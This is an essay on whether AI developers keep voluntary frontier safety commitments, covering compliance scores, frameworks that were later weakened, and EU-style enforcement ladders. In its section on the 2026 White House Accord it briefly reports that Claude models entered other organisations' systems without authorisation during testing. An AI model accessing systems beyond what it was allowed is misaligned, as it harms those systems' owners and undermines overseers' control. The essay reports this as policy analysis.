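# Securing Compliance with Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments through Assistance and Enforcement

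## What AI developers have promised

A frontier AI model is a model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains or deploys such models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the usual American examples. Developers make a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of data over weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. After the run, the developer tests the model and deploys it to the public, to selected customers or to its own staff.

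Many researchers and governments worry that the most capable AI models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into important computer systems, or that a model could act in ways its developer did not intend. Since 2023, developers have responded largely with voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law required them to make. A promise still counts as voluntary if a law later attaches consequences to it, as has begun to happen in California and the European Union. A signatory is a developer that formally accepts a set of commitments, and compliance is conduct that matches a commitment's wording. Several of the promises below are worded so that it is hard to think of any conduct that would break them.

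### Washington in 2023, Seoul in 2024

The Biden White House published the first large set of commitments in July 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first of the sixteen companies to sign, and Apple, Palantir and others joined later. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their systems' security, to make progress toward sharing information, and to develop technology for detecting AI-generated content. They also made promises about cybersecurity, research on risks to society, public reporting on what their systems can do, and ways for third parties to report problems. FedScoop describes the commitments as largely future-oriented and without explicit rules. For example, a single meeting about information sharing would arguably satisfy the promise to "make progress" on it.

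The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. They promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach to safety. According to the UK government's press release, they also promised that in the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they had also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks, with a deadline of the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's landing page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

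The Seoul commitments were a step forward in one respect, because signatories promised to publish a document by a set date and anyone can check online whether they did. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much weightier but much harder to check, because it depends on the meaning of "sufficiently", which the signatories largely left to the frameworks that each of them was about to write.

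### The companies' own policies

The research organisation METR first proposed frameworks of this kind, also called frontier safety policies, in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published one as of December 2025.

Most of these promises are built from if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes the general form as follows. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. In the primer's main example, the capability that triggers the commitment is advising a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it.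 It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store such a model.

Commitments to add safeguards once AI reaches a tripwire capability are attractive partly because people can agree to them while disagreeing about when, or whether, that will happen. Someone who expects the capability next year expects real safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to fund little more than some testing.

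It is hard to tell when the "if" has come true. The ideal experiment would ask novices with a model and some basic equipment to build a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model, but nobody can run it. Testers can instead use harmless stand-ins in a laboratory or, as was most common when the primer appeared, put biology and chemistry questions to the model. Each substitute is cheaper than the last but less informative about the tripwire. A model may also do badly in a test only because the testers did not know how to get the best results from it. Some companies therefore leave a buffer, and let the "then" take effect when tests suggest that the capability is near. This is sensible, but it means that the company that made the most important promise usually also judges when it takes effect.

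METR compared the twelve policies. All twelve covered deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Only eight set conditions for halting development. By METR's count, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none, although the Seoul commitments included a promise not to develop or deploy a model in extreme cases.

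The excerpts that METR collected also differ a good deal in how tightly they bind the companies. OpenAI wrote that it does "not deploy" models with a High level of capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Meta wrote that if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards" but left itself to judge what is appropriate. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which does not commit it to using them. In the first version of its framework, which the Carnegie Endowment quotes, Google DeepMind said it would put deployment or development on hold if its safeguards were not ready, "or implement additional protocols", which allowed it to keep the promise without pausing.

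### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of text plus signatures. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It centres on four layers of controls and audits. One passage addresses models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic had recently reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

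The Accord included no dates. The White House supplied some on 3 December, when it published a set of milestones (CNA, 2026) and members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The table lists the milestones beside the layers they belong to.

| Layer | What each company should do | Milestone of 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as the developer intends) in training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | Announce by 31 December 2026 a process for putting the controls in place; have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027 |
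| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Bring in an independent outside body to assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports of the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find | "Aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord |

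According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls.

These dates are a real improvement because they make compliance easier to check. For example, it will be clear whether each company has an external auditor under contract on 1 January 2027. But the milestones vary in strength. The White House used the word "committed" for the minimum standards, whereas the companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet, so a company could keep that promise even if its committee never met. The milestones, as CNA and Folha de Pernambuco reported them, include a date for hiring an auditor but none for a first audit, so a company could meet all of them without any outsider having tested its controls.

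### How wording decides what anyone can check

Connor Martin was deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. His team negotiated agreements in which companies accepted conditions on such deals. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he judges the Accord by that standard, starting with the verbs it uses.

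The key sentence begins "we believe each company should". Martin rightly writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable. The sentence would still be true if a signatory had no internal controls, as long as its chief executive sincerely believed the company should have some. If the sentence instead said "each company will implement", that company would be in breach.

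Martin finds "will" only near the end, where the companies say that they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This may be slightly too harsh, because the text, most of which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces, also contains the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", where "this" means implementing the controls and audits. The Accord therefore does contain a promise, though it is oddly placed. Better verbs would not be enough to fix the Accord, because its other words are vague. Two meetings in five years might still count as meeting "regularly", and "will implement robust internal controls" would leave the meaning of "robust" open to dispute.

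The four words of the CFIUS standard pull these faults apart. The glosses here are informal ones, not the statute's.

The promise might be effective, meaning that the risk would fall if the company kept it. A commentator in The National Law Review observed that internal controls, internal checks, outside checks and board oversight are a familiar arrangement in banking and other industries. How much they achieve here depends on what the controls are, which the Accord barely specifies.

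An outsider mostly could not verify whether the company had kept its promise. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, pointed out that the signatories neither defined "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposed a way to measure them. The commentator in The National Law Review adds that the Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods.

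The Accord is **monitorable** inside the company, where the board committee keeps receiving reports on the company's conduct. Nothing in the Accord obliges a company to show an audit report to the public or to a regulator.

**Enforceable:** does anything happen after a breach? The Accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it.

There is a reasonable case for loose wording, however. Methods for testing models change quickly, so a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a detailed technical rule, as an article in The National Law Review argues. Microsoft gives a similar reason in its policy for preferring qualitative thresholds. Loose wording may also be necessary to get six competitors to sign anything, and the December milestones show that signatories can make a vague text more precise afterwards, in this case in about nine weeks. These reasons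 support leaving the technical content open, but they do not justify omitting a date or giving nobody the job of deciding whether the company kept its promise.

Take the third layer. The companies believe that each of them should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments" of its controls. A checkable version might run like this (it is an illustration, and no company has accepted it):

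> By 30 June 2027, and every six months after that, the company will give an external auditor the records, systems and staff time needed to test every control in the company's published safety policy. Within 30 days of each audit, the company will publish the auditor's report, listing each control, the test and the result. The company may remove only details that would help an attacker. A panel of three people, whom the signatories choose jointly and pay from a common fund, will decide from the report whether the company has kept this promise and publish its decision.

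The company now commits to giving access and publishing the report by a recurring deadline. The panel uses the report to judge whether the company has complied. No one has to settle in advance which tests are best.

The new wording has its own weaknesses. A panel that the signatories choose may go easy on them. More seriously, the auditor tests only the controls in the company's own policy, so a company with a thin policy could pass every audit. The promise is therefore verifiable and monitorable but not especially effective. It is also no more enforceable than before, because a company that loses before the panel faces no consequence beyond some embarrassment. Martin argues more broadly that companies will put safety first only if violations hurt them more than slowing down would.

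Careful drafting can establish what counts as a breach, but getting developers to keep their promises takes a compliance system with three parts. Technical assistance is the expertise, tools, information, testing or money that enables a developer to comply. Monitoring is regularly collecting information about what the developer does, so that others can judge whether its claims of compliance are true. Sanctions are penalties for a breach, and in a graduated system they start mild and become harsher as breaches become more serious, frequent or persistent.

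## Which promises were kept, and why others were broken

How much developers need such a system depends on how well they keep their promises without one. The fullest evidence concerns the commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen and found published evidence that, on average, a company had kept slightly more than half of what it promised.

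### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House text contains eight commitments but no criteria for deciding whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase quoted from the text. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company works with the weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and gives access only to staff whose jobs require it. Sixteen companies were scored on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

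The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. They also used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They counted only what a company had itself disclosed by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

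The mean score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed a year after the first companies.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had over 15 months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. This is nearly the same finding, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7%. The higher scores could come from signing early, belonging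 to the Forum or being a large AI developer, and sixteen companies are too few to tell which.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights. The average score was 17% according to the paper's abstract and 22.9% according to its results section, apparently because Palantir is listed with zero in the text and full marks in the figures. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. The commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws averaged 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. This is surprising, because companies need to publicize a reward for it to attract reports. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, averaged about 35%.

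Companies scored highest, with an average of 92.2%, on the commitment to watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images, but mostly got the points anyway. The eight that did averaged 83.9%, which was still better than the average for any other commitment.

### What a score of zero means

The mean score of 53% is based on public documents, so it does not measure what share of their promises the companies kept. A company got a zero whenever the researchers found no adequate public document, whether it had done nothing or had done the work without publishing anything about it. A company can have good reason not to publish, since a detailed account of how it guards its model weights would help a thief. Some signatories also largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to guard.

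Points can also mislead, because a company can earn one by describing a practice that works badly. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. There is also no baseline for what the companies would have done without the commitments. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done that anyway to sell their products.

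The scores for public reporting are the most trustworthy. This was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything, so a missing document is evidence of a breach. All sixteen companies described what their main model could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. This difference is probably more informative than the overall mean.

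### Scoring the Seoul commitments

Later assessments have focused on the Seoul commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories in February 2025, when their safety frameworks were due. Ten had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies eventually published against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%.

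The 53% and 18% figures measure different things, so they don't show that compliance fell. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of action, whereas Stelling and colleagues graded the wording of policies against a deliberately ambitious standard. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its document. The rankings are still similar, perhaps partly because both methods favor companies that publish a lot. Of the eight companies in both studies, Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places each time, and Nvidia and Cohere the bottom two.

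### Unable, unsure or unwilling

A developer may break a promise because it cannot comply, does not know what the promise requires, or chooses not to comply. Scholars of international agreements dispute which cause is most common, but the right response to a particular breach depends on its cause. For example, a fine will not help a company run a test that nobody has invented, and advice will not sway a company that has decided to launch whatever happens.

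One way to test for inability is to check whether a similar company has managed it. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so most companies could write much better governance provisions than they have. On risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, it would score only 39%. Inability is more plausible there, because the methods may not exist yet. The test is imperfect, since a company far from the frontier can promise a lot when it is unlikely to have to act on it soon.

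There is good evidence that the promises are hard to interpret. The two scorers of the White House commitments initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 scores, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. Some companies also interpreted the text in their own favour. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting flaws, but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

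A company that would rather not comply can also use ambiguity as an excuse. The most useful evidence of whether it is doing so is often how it acts after someone has told it plainly what the promise means.

#### The Seoul deadline

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the signatories' frameworks, six of the twenty companies that have now signed had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are included.

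Some of the twelve companies that published a framework were late. An earlier version of METR's list had no framework for Nvidia and only a draft for xAI, which released its final version in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

METR lists the missing frameworks but not the companies' reasons, so we can only infer the causes. Inability is a poor explanation for the six, because a framework is a document, and Cohere and Magic, which are far smaller than Google, each produced one. Even a weak framework would have been enough, since Cohere's counts as published despite its score of 8%. Misunderstanding is a better explanation for IBM and Samsung, because each published something it might have thought sufficient. For the six, choice or indifference seems most likely.

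In July 2026, after the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave it a failing grade for safety, Mistral told Axios that the grading penalised open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, and the company argued that businesses can therefore build in the safety controls their own situation requires. A company that leaves safety controls largely to its customers has less reason to write the safety framework it promised, though Mistral did not offer this as an explanation for not having one.

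#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge, because Google denies having broken any promise. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google let anyone use the model for free from 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. Fortune (2025) reported in August that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the model's delayed safety report.

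Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. On 28 April, 34 days after the model's release, it added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. As TIME reported, this document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

Google gave more than one explanation. In early April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because Google considered the release "experimental". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the company publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and would publish the next after making the 2.5 series generally available. A spokesperson told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had reneged on its commitments. Google DeepMind later told TIME that it had shared the model with outside experts and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests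 models.

If Google did all this testing, it had results it could have published, so inability does not explain the late report. The defence that the promise was unclear has some merit. The passages on public reporting that Wang and colleagues quote from the 2023 commitments contain no deadline and leave open whether an experimental version counts as a release. Even PauseAI argues that the late report violated only the spirit of the Seoul commitments. In its view, Google explicitly violated them by not stating whether governments had taken part in the testing.

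But a safety report is most useful when the public can start using a model, and anyone could use this one from the first day. Google also produced the longer document within three weeks of the first critical coverage in Fortune. It most likely chose the reading of its promises that let it launch first. A promise to publish the report "no later than the day the public can use the model, whatever the release is called" would have ruled out that reading.

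### Rewriting a promise before it binds

A developer breaks a promise when its conduct contradicts the wording in force at the time, so it can avoid a breach by changing the wording before it acts.

xAI seems to have done both with a single model. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although Stelling and colleagues note that its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. That looks like a breach, with the complication that the framework was still a draft. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. When xAI published the final version in August, those thresholds were gone. It had also replaced "would" with "may" in several places, so that a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI may notify it.

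Google DeepMind loosened its framework as well. One threshold had covered models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version compares the acceleration only with "historical rates", which is much harder to check. The company also added a provision that lets it justify deploying a model because the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. They point out that without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

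Anthropic made the most important revision in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning, apparently, is that a company that pauses while a close rival continues falls behind without making anyone much safer. Anthropic published its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues treat this as evidence that companies can revise their policies more openly than xAI and Google DeepMind did.

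Of the three causes, this one is choice, but the choice depends on what rivals do. A penalty on Anthropic alone would not address its argument, but a rule that also bound its rivals might.

Accountability also requires more than openness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions for it: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Anthropic explained the change to the public, but no outside body had the power to refuse it.

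Anthropic's revision also means it could follow its own policy and still break its Seoul promise about extreme cases, which has no exception for a company with a close competitor. It might avoid breaking the promise by raising its own thresholds.

In July 2026, according to Axios, seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so readers can reasonably discount the tone, but they can still check the finding by comparing the old and new wording of the commitments.

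A compliance system that punishes only breaches gives developers a reason to rewrite their promises. If a model is about to cross a threshold, editing the policy is much easier than delaying the launch. Penalties strengthen this incentive. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so the company's lawyers might want to delete every precise sentence that creates legal risk.

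Companies should still be allowed to revise their commitments, because some early thresholds were probably in the wrong place, and a company that could never correct a promise would make fewer of them. The rule for revisions should require advance notice, a published comparison of the old and new wording, and reasons for each change. The old wording should also continue to apply to any model already in training when the company gives notice, unless an outside body agrees that the old wording was a mistake. A company would then gain nothing by rewriting its policy because of a test result it had just seen. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge, but only for later models.

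Each cause of non-compliance calls for a different response:

| Cause | Likely example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot comply | Companies lack agreed methods for measuring risk and deciding how much is acceptable | Technical assistance, with extra time while the developer uses it |
| The developer does not know what the promise requires | IBM and Samsung published substitutes for a safety framework | An authoritative ruling on what the wording means, with a new deadline |
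| The developer chooses not to comply | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety report | Monitoring that exposes the breach, and penalties that grow if it continues; where the reason is competition, the same rules for rivals |

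## Why compliance systems combine help with penalties

To match its response to the cause of a breach, an overseer has to know the cause, but often only the company does. A company that misses a deadline can blame a staff shortage or confusing wording, whether or not that was the real reason. An overseer that accepts every such excuse will waste help on companies that are stalling, while one that rejects them all will punish companies that are trying to comply.

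Scholars of international agreements have argued over this problem since the 1990s. They mostly study states, but treaties resemble voluntary commitments in that the parties choose whether to sign and often nobody can force them to comply.

### Two views of why promises fail

Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, describes a dispute between a management approach and an enforcement approach. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known defenders of management, argue that states tend to keep their agreements. In their view, a state that breaks one usually lacks the money, staff or political control to do what it promised, or has read an unclear text differently from everyone else. They therefore recommend building the state's capacity, having a respected body interpret the rule, and making every state's conduct visible. Visibility allows social pressure and reassures compliant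 states that others are not taking advantage of them. Chayes and Chayes thought coercion "as misguided as it is costly", because treaties rarely grant a power to punish and states rarely use that power when they have it.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that this misreads the evidence. They argued that most treaties require only modest changes in behaviour, so states have little reason to cheat and nobody needs to punish them. The important variable is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. States would comply perfectly with an agreement to carry on as before, even without sanctions, but the agreement would change nothing. Downs and his colleagues concluded that "the deeper the agreement is, the greater the punishments required to support it".

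The AI record fits this argument fairly well. The White House signatories all kept the undemanding promise to describe what their models could do. Several leading developers have weakened the much more demanding promise to pause, which may require a company to hold back a finished product while its rivals sell theirs. Nobody has backed such a promise with strong penalties, so it is unknown whether penalties would have stopped developers from weakening it.

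Tallberg's evidence comes from the European Union, whose members must write its directives into national law and then apply them. Both sides can find support in it. Soon after joining in 1995, Finland faced many legal proceedings because the semi-autonomous Åland Islands had their own legislative powers and delayed the country's full adoption of directives. After Finland found a way to handle this, proceedings fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. The problem was a lack of capacity, and Finland solved it through administrative work.

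The Spanish authorities refused to implement the EU's air pollution rules. The rules followed the German approach, so Germany had almost nothing to change, but they conflicted with Spain's existing regulations and would have required a costly upgrade. Advice on how to comply would hardly have changed the Spanish authorities' minds.

Governments tend to blame their breaches on things outside their control, so Tallberg uses a strict test for incapacity. If a government blames pressure from an interest group but still has the final decision, he counts it as unwilling. The same test is useful for AI developers, who may say they cannot delay a launch because investors or competitors would punish them. Even if that pressure is real, the developer still decides when to launch, so better advice or more testing staff won't solve the problem.

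### The European Union's ladder

Tallberg argues that help and penalties work better together than either does alone. He calls the EU's combination a management-enforcement ladder, which starts with help before anyone has broken a rule. The EU has funds that help members adjust to its policies, and it gives new members extra time to meet particularly demanding rules. It has also paid for exchanges between national officials and publishes guidelines on rules that have caused confusion.

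The European Commission, the EU's executive, then looks for breaches. It does some checking itself but relies largely on complaints from citizens, companies and campaign groups. Complaints are cheaper than inspections and give the Commission information it could not get otherwise.

When the European Commission suspects a breach, it first talks informally with the government, which clears up most misunderstandings. If that fails, it sends a letter of formal notice. Börzel (2021) explains in *Why Noncompliance* that the government then has one to two months to respond and that the letter's contents generally stay confidential. The Commission next issues a "reasoned opinion" with its legal case and a deadline, along with a press release that makes the dispute public. If the government still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the European Court of Justice, where governments lose about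 nine times out of ten. A government that ignores the judgment goes through the same steps again, and this time the Court can impose a fine.

Each step makes holding out slightly harder and gives the government another chance to settle. Most governments settle at an early step. The table uses Tallberg's figures for the 1,900 cases that the Commission closed in 1999.

| Stage | Cases that got this far | Cases closed before the next stage |
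|---|---|---|
| Suspected breach | 1,900 | 763 |
| Letter of formal notice | 1,137 | 593 |
| Reasoned opinion | 544 | 435 |
| Referral to the Court | 109 | 40 |
| Judgment | 69 | 46 |
| Second letter of formal notice | 23 | 12 |
| Second reasoned opinion | 11 | 10 |
| Second referral | 1 | 1 |
| Financial penalty | 0 | |

The same pattern holds over longer periods. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 letters of formal notice to the twelve countries that were members for most of that time. Only 38% of these cases reached a reasoned opinion and 11% reached the Court. Countries differed a lot, though, with 3% of Denmark's cases reaching the Court compared with 20% of Italy's. Börzel's data, which run to 2017, show a similar pattern. Of 13,367 reasoned opinions, 4,044 led to a referral and 2,304 to a judgment, and fewer than a hundred cases came back to the Court because a government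 had ignored its judgment.

These numbers alone don't prove that the ladder works. Easy cases would settle first under almost any procedure, and a closed case may reflect a compromise rather than full compliance. There is also no otherwise identical system without the ladder to compare the EU with.

Better evidence comes from the EU's addition of fines as the last step in enforcement. Until 1993 the Commission could respond to an ignored judgment only by starting new proceedings, and the number of ignored judgments kept growing. The possibility of fines helped to clear this backlog, including an eleven-year-old judgment against France. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed daily penalties in 21 cases, ranging from €6,000 to €264,000. The Court had to impose only one of them, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete. Fines may not be the only cause, because in the same decade the Commission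 also encouraged more complaints and began publishing regular reports on each government's breaches. But those measures mostly affect the earlier steps, and the improvement was in compliance with old judgments that governments had ignored.

Whether a penalty secures compliance depends partly on its size and purpose. The Commission's policy is to set fines high enough to cancel whatever a country gains from its breach. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, a country that loses a case can in effect choose between obeying and letting the winner withdraw trade concessions of similar value. When the EU lost a case over its import ban on hormone-treated beef, it accepted the ruling and the other side's right to compensation but kept the ban. By April 2000, according to Tallberg, governments had refused to comply with four of the WTO's 32 final decisions.

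A rich AI developer is in much the same position as the EU was in the beef dispute. The largest daily penalty the Commission proposed in those years would total about €96 million over a year, and a company might well accept that as the price of launching a model before its competitors. To deter the company, the penalty has to scale with what the company gains from the breach, which will usually be far more than it saves by skipping a test.

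The EU's procedure is also too slow for frontier AI. Google's delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro would roughly have fit within the time a government has to answer the first letter. A case takes around two years to go from that letter to the Court, during which a developer can release several models. An enforcement procedure for AI could keep the same steps, but its deadlines would have to be days or weeks, and some steps would have to come before a model's launch.

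The EU's experience carries over well to the question of who should bring cases. EU governments can take each other to court but almost never do, because they fear retaliation and diplomatic trouble. The WTO, which has no independent prosecutor, handled about 30 disputes a year in its early period, while the European Commission opened over 800 cases a year on average in the 1980s and 1990s. AI developers would have similar reasons to keep quiet about each other, because a company that accuses a rival of breaking a promise invites that rival to inspect the accuser's record.

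### When the enforcer prefers dialogue

An independent enforcer may still decide not to enforce. Between 2004 and 2018, the number of cases that the Commission opened fell by 67%, and the number it referred to the Court fell by 87%, although the EU had gained many new members. Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, draw on these figures and about two dozen interviews with EU officials. They argue that the Commission's leaders worried that strict enforcement was eroding governments' support for new legislation, and so switched to friendly, private dialogue. One tool was EU Pilot, a procedure for discussing a complaint before any formal case began. The leaders introduced it even though most of the civil servants who handled breaches opposed it, and these officials complained that it hampered enforcement.

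Other explanations are more flattering. The Commission has credited EU Pilot with solving problems early, which is what a ladder should do. Börzel thinks that non-compliance itself has declined. She also asked legal experts at the member states' offices in Brussels whether the Commission's figures were biased, and more than two-thirds of those who replied saw no systematic bias toward particular countries. This is good evidence that the figures can be used to compare countries, but much weaker evidence about changes over time, because Kelemen and Pavone claim that the Commission became more lenient with every country at once.

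Other researchers explain the change differently. Waters (2023) argues in *The EU Commission* that the EU's repeated crises limited the Commission's ability to act. Hofmann has found that the Commission made it easier for private parties to enforce EU law in national courts, and the number of such cases has risen strongly. These explanations can all be partly true. But if the political explanation is even partly right, a low number of cases at the top of an enforcement ladder can mean either that help is working or that the enforcer has become reluctant to act.

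In April 2026, the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* expressed "strong concern" about the Commission's reluctance to go to court. The Commission had opened 567 new cases in 2024, slightly more than the year before, but the number it closed fell from 1,030 to 535. It had also failed to publish its annual monitoring report for 2024, breaking a practice that dated back to 1983.

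The risk is at least as great with AI, because a government that uses a developer's models, or hopes its country's developers will beat foreign ones, has a reason to keep talking instead of imposing a penalty. Private talks make this easy to hide. A partial remedy would be to require the overseer to publish how many cases are open, how old each is, and why it has not moved the oldest to the next step.

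### Why start with a mild response

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic argument against threatening severe penalties from the start in their 1992 theory of responsive regulation. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Advice and persuasion form the wide base, where a regulator should do most of its work. Warnings come next, then fines and criminal penalties, and at the tip the regulator suspends or revokes the company's licence. The regulator moves up when a company resists and back down when it cooperates.

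*Enforcement concepts and styles* (van der Heijden and Batura, 2023) argues that regulators cannot afford to punish everyone and that most companies will comply with fairly light supervision. Treating those companies as criminals wastes money and can make them less cooperative. But some companies will take advantage of a regulator that never punishes. Starting with persuasion lets the regulator find out which kind of company it is dealing with, even when it cannot see why the company broke a rule. A warning will be enough to correct a company that misunderstood the rule, but not one that is stalling.

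Elinor Ostrom reached a similar principle in *Governing the Commons* (1990) by studying communities that share fisheries, forests or irrigation water. In the communities whose arrangements lasted, people who broke a rule usually received a light penalty at first and a heavier one if the breach was serious or repeated. Other users, or officials answerable to them, imposed the penalties. Even a token fine shows the offender and everyone else that someone is watching, without driving away a person who broke the rule once in an emergency.

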